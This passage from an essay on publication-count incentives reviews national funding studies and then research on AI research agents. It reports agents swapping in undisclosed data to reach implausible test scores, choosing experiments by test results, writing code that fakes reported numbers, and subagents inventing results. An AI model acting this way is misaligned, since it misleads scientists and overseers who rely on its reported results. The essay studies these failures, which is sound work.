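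*Nanopublications* (2018) describes a collection of over 10 million nanopublications, mostly from the life sciences. Even a system designed for tiny findings and machine readers needs some protection against flooding. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) describes a newer network, which accepts only signed items. The network limits how many items each account can publish, and gives higher limits to accounts that trusted members vouch for. In May 2026, one of its public servers held 79,672 items, and a single bot had signed about 41% of those that the server could trace to a known account.

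Defenders of repetition also argue that science has too little of it. Tomašev and colleagues call some redundancy healthy, because a null result can come from contamination or faulty equipment, and a second attempt may reveal the mistake. If agents can repeat experiments with little effort, their duplicates could serve as the replications that scientists seldom have time to do.

### When five reports are one study

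Repeated results are good evidence only if each could have been wrong independently of the others. Suppose an agent tests a new training method on a single dataset and estimates that it improves accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error (how much such an estimate typically varies by chance) of 1 point. A gain of 1.5 standard errors has a p-value of about 0.13, which is not statistically significant.

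The agent now writes five reports of this result under different titles, and a meta-analysis treats them as five independent studies, which reduces the calculated standard error to 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. The same gain of 1.5 points now appears to be 3.4 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0008, so weak evidence looks convincing even though there is no new data. If the method had no effect, a meta-analysis that counted every result five times would find a significant effect 38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

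Real duplicates are rarely identical, so it helps to have a formula for cases in between. If n reports are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Five reports with ρ = 1 are worth one, and with ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 1.7. Adding more copies soon stops helping, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand reports are worth slightly less than two.

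There is some evidence that errors in AI systems are this correlated. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study in which nine AI judges from seven model families shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula. The study tested judging rather than experiments, so the figure for repeated research could be higher or lower.

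Repeating a test can reveal different errors depending on what changes. If the same agent repeats the test on new data, it can find out whether the first result was luck, but it will probably repeat any programming mistake it tends to make. A different model working on the original data is less likely to make the same mistake, but it can't find out whether the result was luck. Gusev and Bernal Neira had one company's models check work from another's, and they say this reduces shared errors but does not remove them. Tomašev and colleagues would pay an independent laboratory to repeat the experiment, and keep the auditors from knowing whose result they were testing.

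Automatic merging solves the problem of the five reports only if each one identifies its dataset. Software that groups sentences by meaning will put all five together, but it would do the same with reports of five separate experiments. Only the records attached to the reports distinguish the two cases, and an operator who is paid per finding has little reason to fill them in carefully. Machine reading therefore greatly weakens the objection to disclosed slicing, but it does much less to address hidden slicing and duplication.

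### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence could answer, at least in part.

- Did counting change what scientists published? If governments paid for papers and scientists carried on as before, agents have no human distortion to repeat.
- Do agents inflate their results when nobody rewards them for it? If so, having no career does not keep them honest, and an operator who stops counting will still receive inflated papers.
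- Does a reward or an instruction change their behaviour? The models of effort and selection predict that it does. If agents inflate equally under every reward, the cause is something other than the count.
- Do agents repeat themselves and split their findings? An agent could exaggerate constantly and still put everything into one paper, so evidence of inflation doesn't settle this.
- What do operators do with agents when their own careers depend on a count? If they use them mainly to publish more, well-behaved agents will not be enough.
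- Can checking keep up? Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced eight proposals for laboratory research as well as the 45 potential papers. At three working days for each item, reviewing a few weeks of output would take one person more than seven months. Reliable automated checking would make thin and repetitive papers a nuisance that software could mostly clear away. Without it, many of them will enter the literature before anyone has read them carefully.

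## Did paying for publications change what scientists published?

Human scientists have already worked under incentives like these. In the late 1980s, several governments began to tie part of their university funding to research performance, and some measured it mainly by counting publications. Citation databases go back decades, so researchers can compare what scientists published before and after. But none of the governments discussed here chose at random which universities to fund this way, and most changed other things at the same time, so specialists still disagree about the best-known case.

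### Australia

In the mid-1990s, the Australian government began distributing research money to universities by a formula that included the number of publications, research income, and graduate student numbers or completion rates. Quality counted for little in the formula. Many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) found that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles and their citations, had grown by 25% in a decade, although people had expected the strain on universities to reduce output. Meanwhile, the country's citation impact had dropped from sixth place among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and it was falling further behind ninth place. Butler compared two universities that had managed research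 differently since the late 1980s and concluded that the main cause of the growth in output was a culture of evaluation that counted papers with little regard for their quality. Her *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003) showed that output had grown most in journals at the lower end of the impact scale.

One of her measures was relative citation impact, which *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023) describes as a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers. A country with 2% of each scores 1. If its share of papers grows to 2.5% and its share of citations stays the same, its score falls to 0.8. In most of the countries Butler compared, the score rose along with the share of papers, but Australia was an exception.

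Fourteen years later, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, extended the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. In their data, Australia's share of output and the quality of its research both rose after the funding change. They argue that paying for output, if it affects quality at all, improves it. The *Journal of Informetrics* printed comments from Butler and several other specialists, and a reply from van den Besselaar and colleagues.

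The timing complicates Butler's argument, because Australia fell from sixth place to tenth before the formula had paid out any money. Butler replied that universities knew about the policy and had begun to respond well before it took effect, according to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019). This is plausible, since a university that expects the government to pay for papers has a reason to start early. But it also weakens the natural experiment, because without a firm starting date, almost any change in the late 1980s or 1990s could count as a response.

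Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In her reply, Butler pointed out that Australians had published more in both high-impact and low-impact journals, but that their output had grown faster in the low-impact ones. Suppose a country publishes 50 papers in strong journals, with ten citations each, and 50 in weak journals, with four each. The average is 7 citations per paper. If it later publishes 60 papers in strong journals and 90 in weak ones, with the same citations per paper in each group, its total citations rise from 700 to 960, but the average falls to 6.4.

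A country can raise its average citations per paper from 7 to 8 and still fall in the rankings if its rivals go from 7 to 9. This may explain part of the dispute, since Butler relied on relative measures, while van den Besselaar and colleagues reported that the average impact of an Australian paper had increased. Martin (2017) tried to reconcile the two sides in *When social scientists disagree*. Gareev and Peker report that he thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims.

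The choice of data can even make research appear to decline when it hasn't. In *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, Leydesdorff recalled an older argument about whether British research was deteriorating. He attributed the apparent decline to two of the analysts' decisions. They had divided the credit for each paper among its authors' countries, which made growing international collaboration look like a loss, and they had used a fixed list of journals, which missed new developments. With a list that changed over time, Britain was not losing ground.

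Data from Russia suggest that Butler could be right about journals and her critics right about citations. Gareev and Peker studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021 and found that higher output per researcher went with a smaller share of papers in the top quarter of journals. But over the usual range of values, it also went with more citations than is normal for the field.

None of this evidence tests for slicing. The extra papers in Australia's lower-ranked journals could have been slices, small but complete studies, or work that researchers would once have put in a local report. Somebody would have to read the papers to tell which they were.

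### Norway's graded count

Norway designed its own publication indicator in 2003 and 2004. According to Schneider's *Publications or Citations*, the designers knew about Butler's findings and wanted to prevent researchers from publishing more with less effort. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked. An article in an ordinary academic journal earned one point, and an article in a leading journal earned three. Leading journals could account for at most a fifth of a field's publications. Co-authors shared the points, so an ordinary article with four authors earned each of them 0.25. From 2006, the points determined about 2% of the funding for universities and colleges.

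Sharing the points removes the benefit of adding a colleague's name to a paper, but it doesn't discourage researchers from splitting one paper into two. The higher rate for leading journals does, but only for their best work. A study good enough for a leading journal earns three points there, but only two if it is split into two ordinary papers. Splitting it into three ordinary papers earns the same three points, and splitting it into four earns one more. If the study would have gone to an ordinary journal anyway, splitting it in two doubles the points.

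Between 2004 and 2012, Norway's total points rose by 82%, and its number of publications in Web of Science, a group of databases that includes the Science Citation Index, rose by 69%. Citation impact and the mix of journals stayed fairly stable. Aagaard and colleagues found no evidence in publication data, interviews, or surveys of researchers and managers that the indicator had led to slicing. They thought a few individuals had probably behaved badly, but not enough to affect the national trends.

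The indicator caused only part of this growth. Web of Science publications were already increasing before it existed, and research funding rose sharply over the same period. Aagaard and colleagues still concluded that it had probably contributed, mostly among people who had published little. The number of researchers who published anything in a given year almost tripled, while research staff grew by only about a fifth. The evaluation also reports that total points rose by 82% and the average per publishing researcher fell by 9%, which implies that the number doubled rather than tripled, but either way it grew far faster than the staff. Those who published wrote 20% more papers for ordinary journals and 10% more for leading ones. Large-scale slicing by established authors should have raised their output by much more, though a 20% increase leaves room for some slicing.

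Money may not have been the main motive. The cash value of a point fell considerably over the period, but output kept growing at the same rate. The designers had warned that the indicator was unsuitable for judging individuals, but many institutions used it to set targets for each researcher and published comparisons of points. The indicator could therefore matter a great deal to researchers, even though it decided only 2% of their university's funding.

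Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared Norway with Australia in 2016. According to the review *Science of science* (2022), they found that Norway avoided both the falling impact and the shift to lower-impact journals that Butler had reported in Australia. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, objected that the comparison's evidence contradicted its conclusion that the Norwegian model performed better. The dispute affects whether anyone designing a count should bother to grade journals. If Australian quality never fell, Norway's grading may have protected against a problem that a plain count does not cause.

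A recent change in Norway will allow a better test. Publication points stopped affecting university funding in 2025, according to *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024), an announcement from Kanalregisteret, Norway's register of publication channels. The points still affect funding for research institutes and the health sector, and Norway continues to record publications. If the points caused many of the extra papers, university output should fall relative to output from the institutes over the next few years. It may fall slowly, because researchers have had nearly twenty years to get used to the points.

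### Italy

Italy tied publications to individual careers through a national accreditation for professorships that began in 2012. D'Angelo (2024), in *Examining “Salami slicing” publications as a side-effect of research performance evaluation*, analysed the publication records of more than 25,000 science professors. After the accreditation began, they published significantly more, and their papers became less original. D'Angelo found no evidence linking either trend to slicing (splitting one study into several papers), although one would expect slicing to produce both.

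This result depends heavily on how D'Angelo measured originality. Nobody could read everything that 25,000 professors had published, so he compared the papers' reference lists using bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as related if they cite the same sources. If a professor's papers keep citing the same works, their bibliographies count as less original. Slices of one study usually look unoriginal by this measure. Four papers from the weekend study, for example, would all cite the same earlier research on deleting training data. But so would four separate experiments by someone who had worked on deletion for years. D'Angelo adjusted for how specialised each author was, and he acknowledges that the method identifies papers on related topics, which may not be slices of the same study.

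Not finding slicing is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't happen. The statistical models also explained just 30% to 40% of the variation between professors, and a study of one country over time cannot easily separate the effects of the accreditation from those of other changes in Italian universities. D'Angelo did not find the feared side effects of quantitative assessment and takes the results as support for it, but an indirect test can't justify so much confidence. A more convincing test would be to have specialists examine a few hundred pairs of papers with very similar reference lists and judge whether both papers in each pair used the same data.

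A different Italian scheme gave universities a reason to misuse authorship. The national assessment of research from 2004 to 2010 asked them to submit up to three pieces of work per professor. An excellent piece scored 1, and each missing piece lowered the score by half a point. In *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018) suspected that universities might ask productive researchers to add idle colleagues as authors on their papers.

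D'Angelo and Abramo began with 20,512 science professors and picked out those who had published nothing from 2004 to 2010 but did publish between 2012 and 2016. If these professors were being given authorship as a gift, it would probably come from colleagues at their own university. At several universities, an unusually large share of their papers did have only authors from the same university. In the journal version, however, D'Angelo and Abramo concluded that the evidence did not support the suspicion of gift authorship. Such papers could also be common because junior staff and people returning to research may find it easiest to collaborate locally.

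### Choosing the cheapest publication

Scientists can also raise a count by switching to publications that take less work. Purnell noticed that conference papers made up a rapidly growing share of Indonesian research. The increase was far above the global norm, and no other country in Southeast Asia had a similar one. Promotion guidelines from 2012 and 2014 encouraged Indonesian academics to publish in internationally indexed sources, but did not distinguish conference papers from journal articles. Conference papers are generally shorter and, in many fields, easier to get accepted.

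A database can make conference papers appear to increase just by adding more conferences. Purnell guarded against this by measuring conference papers as a share of each country's output and by checking more than one database. He also found that Indonesia was hosting more of the conferences where its researchers published most. He concludes that academics may have found it easier to win promotion with conference papers. Later guidelines gave journal articles slightly more weight.

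In Britain, the shift was in the other direction, toward journal articles. Universities there choose which publications to submit to the national research assessment, and Purnell cites a study in which journal articles rose from 57% of submissions in 2001 to 77% in 2014. Although the rules differed, the mix of publications in both countries shifted toward whatever seemed to bring the most reward for the effort. This is less harmful than slicing, since a conference paper can report a complete study. But it suggests that if an operator counts an agent's "findings" without defining the word, the agent may settle on whatever qualifies with the least effort.

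### A century of individual careers

National totals can rise simply because a country has more scientists, so Fanelli and Larivière examined individual researchers in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (2016). They reasoned that if growing pressure had made slicing and duplication common, each scientist should be publishing more than scientists used to. Their sample contained 41,427 researchers from North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand who first published between 1900 and 1998. They included only researchers with at least three initials, to avoid mixing up people with the same name. They counted the papers from the first 15 years of each career, when the pressure is supposed to be greatest.

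Papers per researcher had increased, but co-authors per paper had increased faster. Fanelli and Larivière adjusted for this by dividing each researcher's number of papers by their average number of co-authors. Someone with 12 papers and an average of two co-authors gets a score of 6, and so does someone with 30 papers and an average of five. On this measure, productivity had not increased over the century, and in most fields it had declined. The number of first-author papers per researcher had also fallen slightly since the 1950s; the first author has usually done most of the work. Fanelli and Larivière concluded that the popular belief in a flood of sliced, duplicated and false papers was "likely to be incorrect or at least exaggerated".

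In Belgium, Italy, Spain and Portugal, however, the rate of first-author papers had tripled since the 1980s. Fanelli and Larivière think scientists in southern Europe had mostly moved from journals in their own languages to English-language journals in the database. If so, output there appeared to grow mainly because scientists changed where they published.

The study limits how much slicing can have increased, but less than it seems to, because slicing can increase without raising the number of papers a scientist publishes each year. Suppose a scientist in 1950 finished one study a year and wrote one paper on it, while a scientist in 1995 needed two years for a study and split it into two papers. Both published one paper a year, but only the scientist in 1995 was slicing. Fanelli and Larivière acknowledge that the effort behind each paper may have grown, which they could not measure. They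 also left out people who stopped publishing within 15 years, and their youngest researchers began in 1998, before many of the national schemes had started.

Scientists may have responded to the pressure to publish mainly by collaborating more. If five researchers each write one paper and put all five names on it, each of them gains five publications for the effort of one, because the usual metrics give every author full credit. This takes much less work than splitting one study into several papers.

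Scientists may have avoided splitting their results into more papers because adding coauthors was an easier way to raise their numbers. A research agent whose operator counts papers cannot raise its count that way, because adding a name to a paper does not create another paper. But it can produce extra papers with very little effort, so splitting results may be its easiest option. The record of individual scientists is therefore less reassuring about agents than about people.

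Scientists in every discipline report high pressure to publish, especially in Britain and North America, but these surveys add little because, as Fanelli and Larivière point out, nobody knows how closely the reported feelings match behaviour. Researchers in the United States and Britain report more pressure and publish more than most, but their adjusted output has not grown over time. An earlier analysis of corrections and retractions found no evidence of lower integrity among scientists who publish faster, or in countries that evaluate research by numbers. Retractions are an imperfect measure, however, because a journal is unlikely to retract a paper for being one slice of a larger study if every statement in it is true.

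### Slices and duplicates in medicine

Medical researchers have searched directly for sliced papers, and their estimates of the share range from 0.4% to 11.6%, depending on the specialty. Part of this spread probably comes from differences in definition. Several of the studies were designed to measure duplicate or redundant publication in general, and there is no agreed line between slicing and a reasonable division of a large project. For example, if a clinical trial produces one paper on whether a drug works and another on its side effects, some editors would call that slicing and others would not.

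These estimates are probably too low. Investigators have tended to overlook less prominent journals, and a reader needs to know a subject well to notice that two papers describe the same patients. Software can detect copied text, but it helps little when researchers write each slice from scratch. Complete duplicates are easier to recognise. One search of 70 ophthalmology journals from 1997 to 2000 found that they made up 1.39% of articles, not counting partial overlap.

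Journals also address slicing less often than duplicate publication. Of 209 journals in epidemiology, public health and general medicine, 49% had an explicit policy on duplicate publication and only 13% had one on slicing. Both practices clearly happen, but figures like these can't show whether payment causes them. To find out, researchers would need to run the same search in places that paid for each paper and places that did not, or in the same place before and after payments began.

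### The missing null results

Slicing is hard to recognise even when reading the paper, but inflation shows up across the literature, because too many studies report significant results. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to classify 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. They compared the models' answers with those of human research assistants and experts. Among articles that used statistical methods, fewer than 2% of abstracts reported only null results, while more than 90% of articles highlighted a significant result.

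A simple calculation shows how strongly publication must favor significant results. Suppose each study tests one hypothesis, 90% of the hypotheses are true, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. With a 5% false-positive rate, 72.5% of studies would produce a significant result. For 98% of published results to be significant, a significant result would have to be about 19 times as likely to be published as a null one. If only half of the hypotheses are true and studies detect half of the real effects, which is probably more realistic, the ratio is about 130. Briggs and colleagues use a more careful model and also get a range of roughly ten to a hundred or more. Smaldino and McElreath's assumption that new null results never get published is therefore only a small exaggeration for political science.

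Briggs and colleagues cannot say how much of this filtering authors do and how much journals do, but other research they cite suggests that authors do a lot of it. In one programme of social science experiments, null results were less likely to be published largely because the researchers never wrote them up. In a study of confidential journal submissions, manuscripts already showed signs of p-hacking when they arrived, and peer review made little difference. An author who expects journals to reject a null result has good reason not to submit it.

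The most informative comparison is between standard articles and registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. In psychology, 96% of standard articles had significant results, according to a study that Briggs and colleagues cite, but only 44% of registered reports did. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so the format may not explain the entire gap. But the gap is large and in the direction one would expect if authors and journals had been selecting for positive results.

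### Verdicts on the four effects

Paying for publications probably increases their number. Both sides of the Australian dispute accept that the country's share of output grew, and output also rose in Norway and Italy after their reforms. The size of the effect is much less certain, because research budgets and databases were growing too. In Norway, much of the increase came from people who had published little before, which may be what the government wanted.

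It remains unproven that payment causes slicing, but the studies that looked for it could easily have missed it. If one Norwegian paper in twenty had been an unnecessary slice, the total would have been only about 5% higher, which would be impossible to detect within growth of 69%. The evidence counts against widespread slicing among established scientists, but it can't rule out a moderate amount, particularly in lower-ranked journals.

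There is almost no evidence on whether paying for publications increased duplication. The medical searches show that duplication happens, but none of the studies of national funding schemes measured it separately. The decline in originality in Italy is compatible with more duplication, but reference lists can't reliably show this, because they look much the same whether a paper repeats an old result or reports a new one on the same subject.

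The evidence is strongest for inflation, but it links inflation to a preference for positive results, not to counting papers. Fanelli and Larivière note signs that this bias has grown in recent decades and may be greater where researchers publish more, but they consider the causes highly speculative. An operator who counts only an agent's positive findings would put the agent in the same conditions that political scientists work under.

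## Do research agents inflate their results unprompted?

Judging how much harm such an operator would do requires knowing how agents behave when nobody asks for a positive finding. Since 2025, several groups have looked for inflated results in agents' papers, code and run logs under roughly these conditions. None of them rewarded agents for the number of papers produced, so their results provide a baseline for studying the effect of such rewards but don't measure it.

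In 2025, Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the first version of Sakana's AI Scientist, an early research agent. They found that many of its experiments failed because of coding errors and that some of its papers contained made-up numbers. Later studies of other systems range from alarming to reassuring.

### Four tests on an invented puzzle

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that takes a research idea through literature review, experiments and a written report. They invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The agent has to develop a program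 that learns to predict the labels from examples. As usual in machine learning, the examples are split into a training set to learn from, a validation set for choosing between versions of the program, and a test set that researchers should use only once, at the end.

Luo and colleagues first tested how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. They prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, and asked each system to pick four. The systems saw only the names and the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory chose without regard to difficulty, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the 945 runs where it made a choice. AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets. The easiest of five groups accounted for 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the previous scores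 were hidden. This looks like cherry-picking, but high previous scores are also harder to beat, so choosing easy datasets would not necessarily make the agent's own method look better.

The second test looked for data leakage, where the test answers influence training. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. No program can predict random flips, so one trained without the test labels should score at most about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest leakage. Neither system leaked test data into training in any of its 20 runs. But AI Scientist v2 reported a test accuracy of 100% in three runs and 97% in a fourth. In these runs it had replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or data it had made itself, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of them,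 it logged faster prototyping as the reason. Readers would still see a perfect score on a task where the score should have been about 80% at most.

The same runs also contain evidence against a general tendency to make results look impressive. In five of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported a test score within half a percentage point of 50%, the score expected from guessing because the two labels were equally common.

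For the third test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels to lower one of the measures, and recorded which measure the agents reported. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, although it was the less flattering of the two in half of them. It chose the measure while planning the experiment, before it had any results. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure. All three were among the ten runs where that measure looked better, but a difference of three in ten against none in ten could easily be chance. AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures in 16 of its 40 runs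 and reported something else, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. The agents seem to have chosen measures arbitrarily rather than to inflate their results, though this is still bad science.

The fourth test did find a consistent bias. Both systems run several experiments and then use an internal scoring step to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues collected sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and ran the scoring step again. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and choose as before. The table shows how often each system chose the experiments with the best and the worst training and validation scores, in 200 trials per condition.

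| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

The reversal is artificial. A careful researcher would suspect a bug if an experiment did very well in validation and terribly on the test set, so moving away from that experiment is partly sensible. But AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores about half the time, which is harder to justify.

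### How a real number can mislead

Choosing which version of a method to report by its test score can inflate a paper's results even if every number in the paper is correct. Suppose an agent tries ten versions of a new method, and each has a true accuracy of 70%, the same as the old method. On a test set of 1,000 examples, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 percentage points.

1. The agent runs all ten versions on the test set. By luck, some score above 70% and some below.
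2. It keeps the version with the highest score. If the scores vary independently, the best of ten will be about 72.2% on average.
3. It compares this with the old method, which had only one try and scores 70% on average.
4. It writes a paper reporting an improvement of 2.2 points.

Anyone who reruns the code on the same test set will get the same 72.2%. On new examples, the winning version would fall back to 70% on average. With a hundred versions, the expected best test score is 73.6%. If the agent had chosen a version by its validation score and used the test set once, the expected result would be 70% no matter how many versions it tried.

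The bias depends on the size of the test set. With the 10,000 examples Luo and colleagues used in this test, the score of the best of ten versions would be only about 0.7 points too high. The bias is also smaller if the versions tend to make the same mistakes. It is worst when the test set is small and experiments take very little effort to run, and agents reduce that effort. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, warns of a similar problem in economics, where coding agents can quickly search through many ways of setting up a statistical analysis and leave more of those choices hidden.

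This has the same effect as p-hacking, but no agent needs to decide to p-hack, because the developers built the selection step into the system. It should be one of the easier distortions to fix, since developers can keep the test scores out of that step. Outsiders who see only the paper have a harder time detecting it. Luo and colleagues found that an automated auditor did little better than chance until it also had the run logs and code.

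### Papers that do not match their code

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, looked for a more blatant problem, namely papers describing experiments that the agent's code does not perform. They give a coding agent a paper and its code. The coding agent first lists every numerical result and figure as a separate claim. It then reads the code and any stored results, which is sometimes enough to confirm or refute a claim. For the remaining claims, it runs the experiments. Each claim gets one of six verdicts. It may be verified, or the coding agent may be unable to check it, either because there are no relevant code files or because they provide insufficient evidence. The other three verdicts count as fabrication:

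- Data fabrication: the code uses different data from those the paper describes.
- Experiment fabrication: the code carries out a different procedure.
- Result fabrication: the reported number differs from the one the code produces.

One conference paper, for example, reported that its method had a success rate of 85.5%, where success meant reaching a task's goal within a limited number of steps. The code generated this rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of measuring it.

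Chen and colleagues tried to check 6,978 claims from 144 papers. They verified half of the claims, could not check 29%, and classified 21% as fabricated. The papers came from three automated systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS) and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. The rates varied widely.

| Source | Verified claims | Uncheckable claims | Fabricated claims | Papers with any fabrication |
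|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Among the claims that could be checked, 37% were fabricated in accepted conference papers and 64% in rejected ones. This is weak evidence that the accepted papers were more reliable, because few of their claims could be checked. People also helped produce the conference papers, and some of them may have asked for impressive results, so the three automated systems are better evidence of what agents do unprompted.

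"Fabrication" is a strong word for some of these cases, since Chen and colleagues use it for honest mistakes as well as invention. In about 40% of the cases, the code used mock data in place of real data, or fixed or simulated values in place of part of an experiment. Many of the rest involved wrong formulas, steps in the wrong order or numbers that didn't match the agent's own logs. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the errors made the results look better, and an agent that gets a formula wrong will sometimes make its own method look worse. Errors in either direction make a paper unreliable, but only errors that tend to flatter the result are evidence of inflation.

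The rates are also more likely to be too low than too high. Human experts reviewed 144 fabrications that the coding agent, Claude Code, had reported in a sample of 30 papers, and confirmed 142. But they did not search for fabrications it had missed. When Chen and colleagues ran another coding agent, Codex, on the same papers, it raised more false alarms but found 270 fabrications that the experts confirmed, nearly twice as many. AI reviewers that read only the conference papers missed more than 85% of the fabrications that Claude Code found in them.

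Chen and colleagues suggest that agents take shortcuts when they propose an experiment that is too complex for them to program. The difference between AI Scientist and MLR-Agent fits this explanation. AI Scientist is a year older, but it starts from a working codebase and modifies it, while MLR-Agent has to write all its code itself. An agent that can't get an experiment to run but still has to hand in a paper has a reason to take shortcuts. Rewarding it for each paper would strengthen that reason, but MLR-Agent often took shortcuts without any such reward.

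### Agents that gave up their best headlines

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues give a more favourable picture of agents' honesty, though not of their research. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use to spend over six days. One worked on how to shape and control the personas of language models. The other had to design a detector for distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift means that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Both agents were aiming at a leading conference, so they had some reason to make their results look good.

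Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what they expected. Seven of the 11 who answered thought the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick its results. But when the team read the logs and code, they found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more impressive conclusion. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way.

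The persona agent planned to make its main claim that traits spread to behaviour it had not trained, but dropped this after an early null result. It later compared its method with a rival method on equal terms, and the comparison overturned its new main claim too. The other agent had already reached a negative conclusion when repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse it. Instead of reporting a positive result, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

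The logs show that both agents delegated work to subagents, and in five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, but Kirgis and colleagues had told it to double-check its subagents. Without that instruction, some of these errors might have ended up in a paper. One human reviewer also thought the persona paper's results were clearly a product of "post hoc choices". A reader of the logs can confirm that an agent did not conceal an experiment, but judging whether it made a particular choice because of the results takes some interpretation.

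Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses in advance and also reported a negative finding. That brings the sample to only three runs, all honest. If 40% of such runs involved serious misrepresentation, a sample of three would still include no misrepresentation about one time in five. Three runs are enough to show that current agents don't always inflate their results, but too few to show that they rarely do.

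### Weak null results

These agents dropped their claims after very little evidence, although dropping a claim is good practice when the evidence is against it. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper and had worked on the same question, called this "a huge leap".

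An agent can write "we found no effect" after any null result, but the result gives much reason to believe there is no effect only if the experiment had enough power to detect one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain signal inside the model can reveal a shift in the data. The agent runs a small experiment with 20% power, so it would miss a real signal four times out of five. If it finds nothing, and the false-positive rate is 5%, the probability that the signal works falls only from 50% to 46%. With 90% power, the same null result would reduce the probability to about 10%.

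Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The team disagreed because they defined reward hacking in this experiment as deceiving the reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. A weak null result is not very marketable. But the negative claim that no detector can exist is still inflated, because the work does not support that certainty.

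The persona paper is a less clear case, closer to the opposite of inflation. Its agent responded to criticism from AI reviewers by narrowing its claims and adding qualifications until the paper was, in its reviewer's words, "dense and heavily hedged". The agent used only about a third of its token budget and never seriously reconsidered its approach. Kirgis and colleagues note that their instructions may have contributed to this behavior, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report that they had failed.

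If an output count gives null results full credit, the quickest way to complete a paper is to test a hypothesis badly and report no effect. Tests therefore need to meet a minimum standard of quality before their null results earn credit. An operator could require, for example, a statistical power calculation or a range of effect sizes that the experiment can rule out.

### A thousand economics papers

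Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) provides a much larger sample than a few case studies can. Its agents write economics papers on the effects of government policies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) discuss the first 1,000 papers in *Verifying the Verifiers* and say that people cannot feasibly check thousands by hand.

*Project APE*, a summary of the project's methods, describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proposes a question, downloads public data, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts the paper. Eleven models from seven companies rank ideas, review drafts and audit code. A Google model then judges the finished papers in contests against published economics articles. The AI papers were winning between 4.7% and 7.6% of these contests when the economist Scott Cunningham wrote about them in March 2026, according to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' reader's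 guide to his newsletter.

In APE, an agent that can't get the data it needs is supposed to switch to another question, so it has an alternative to inventing data, which Chen and colleagues' agents often did. The project also scans the code for fabricated data, tries to replicate the results, and gives papers that fail these checks extra losses in the competition. APE therefore tests agents under supervision.

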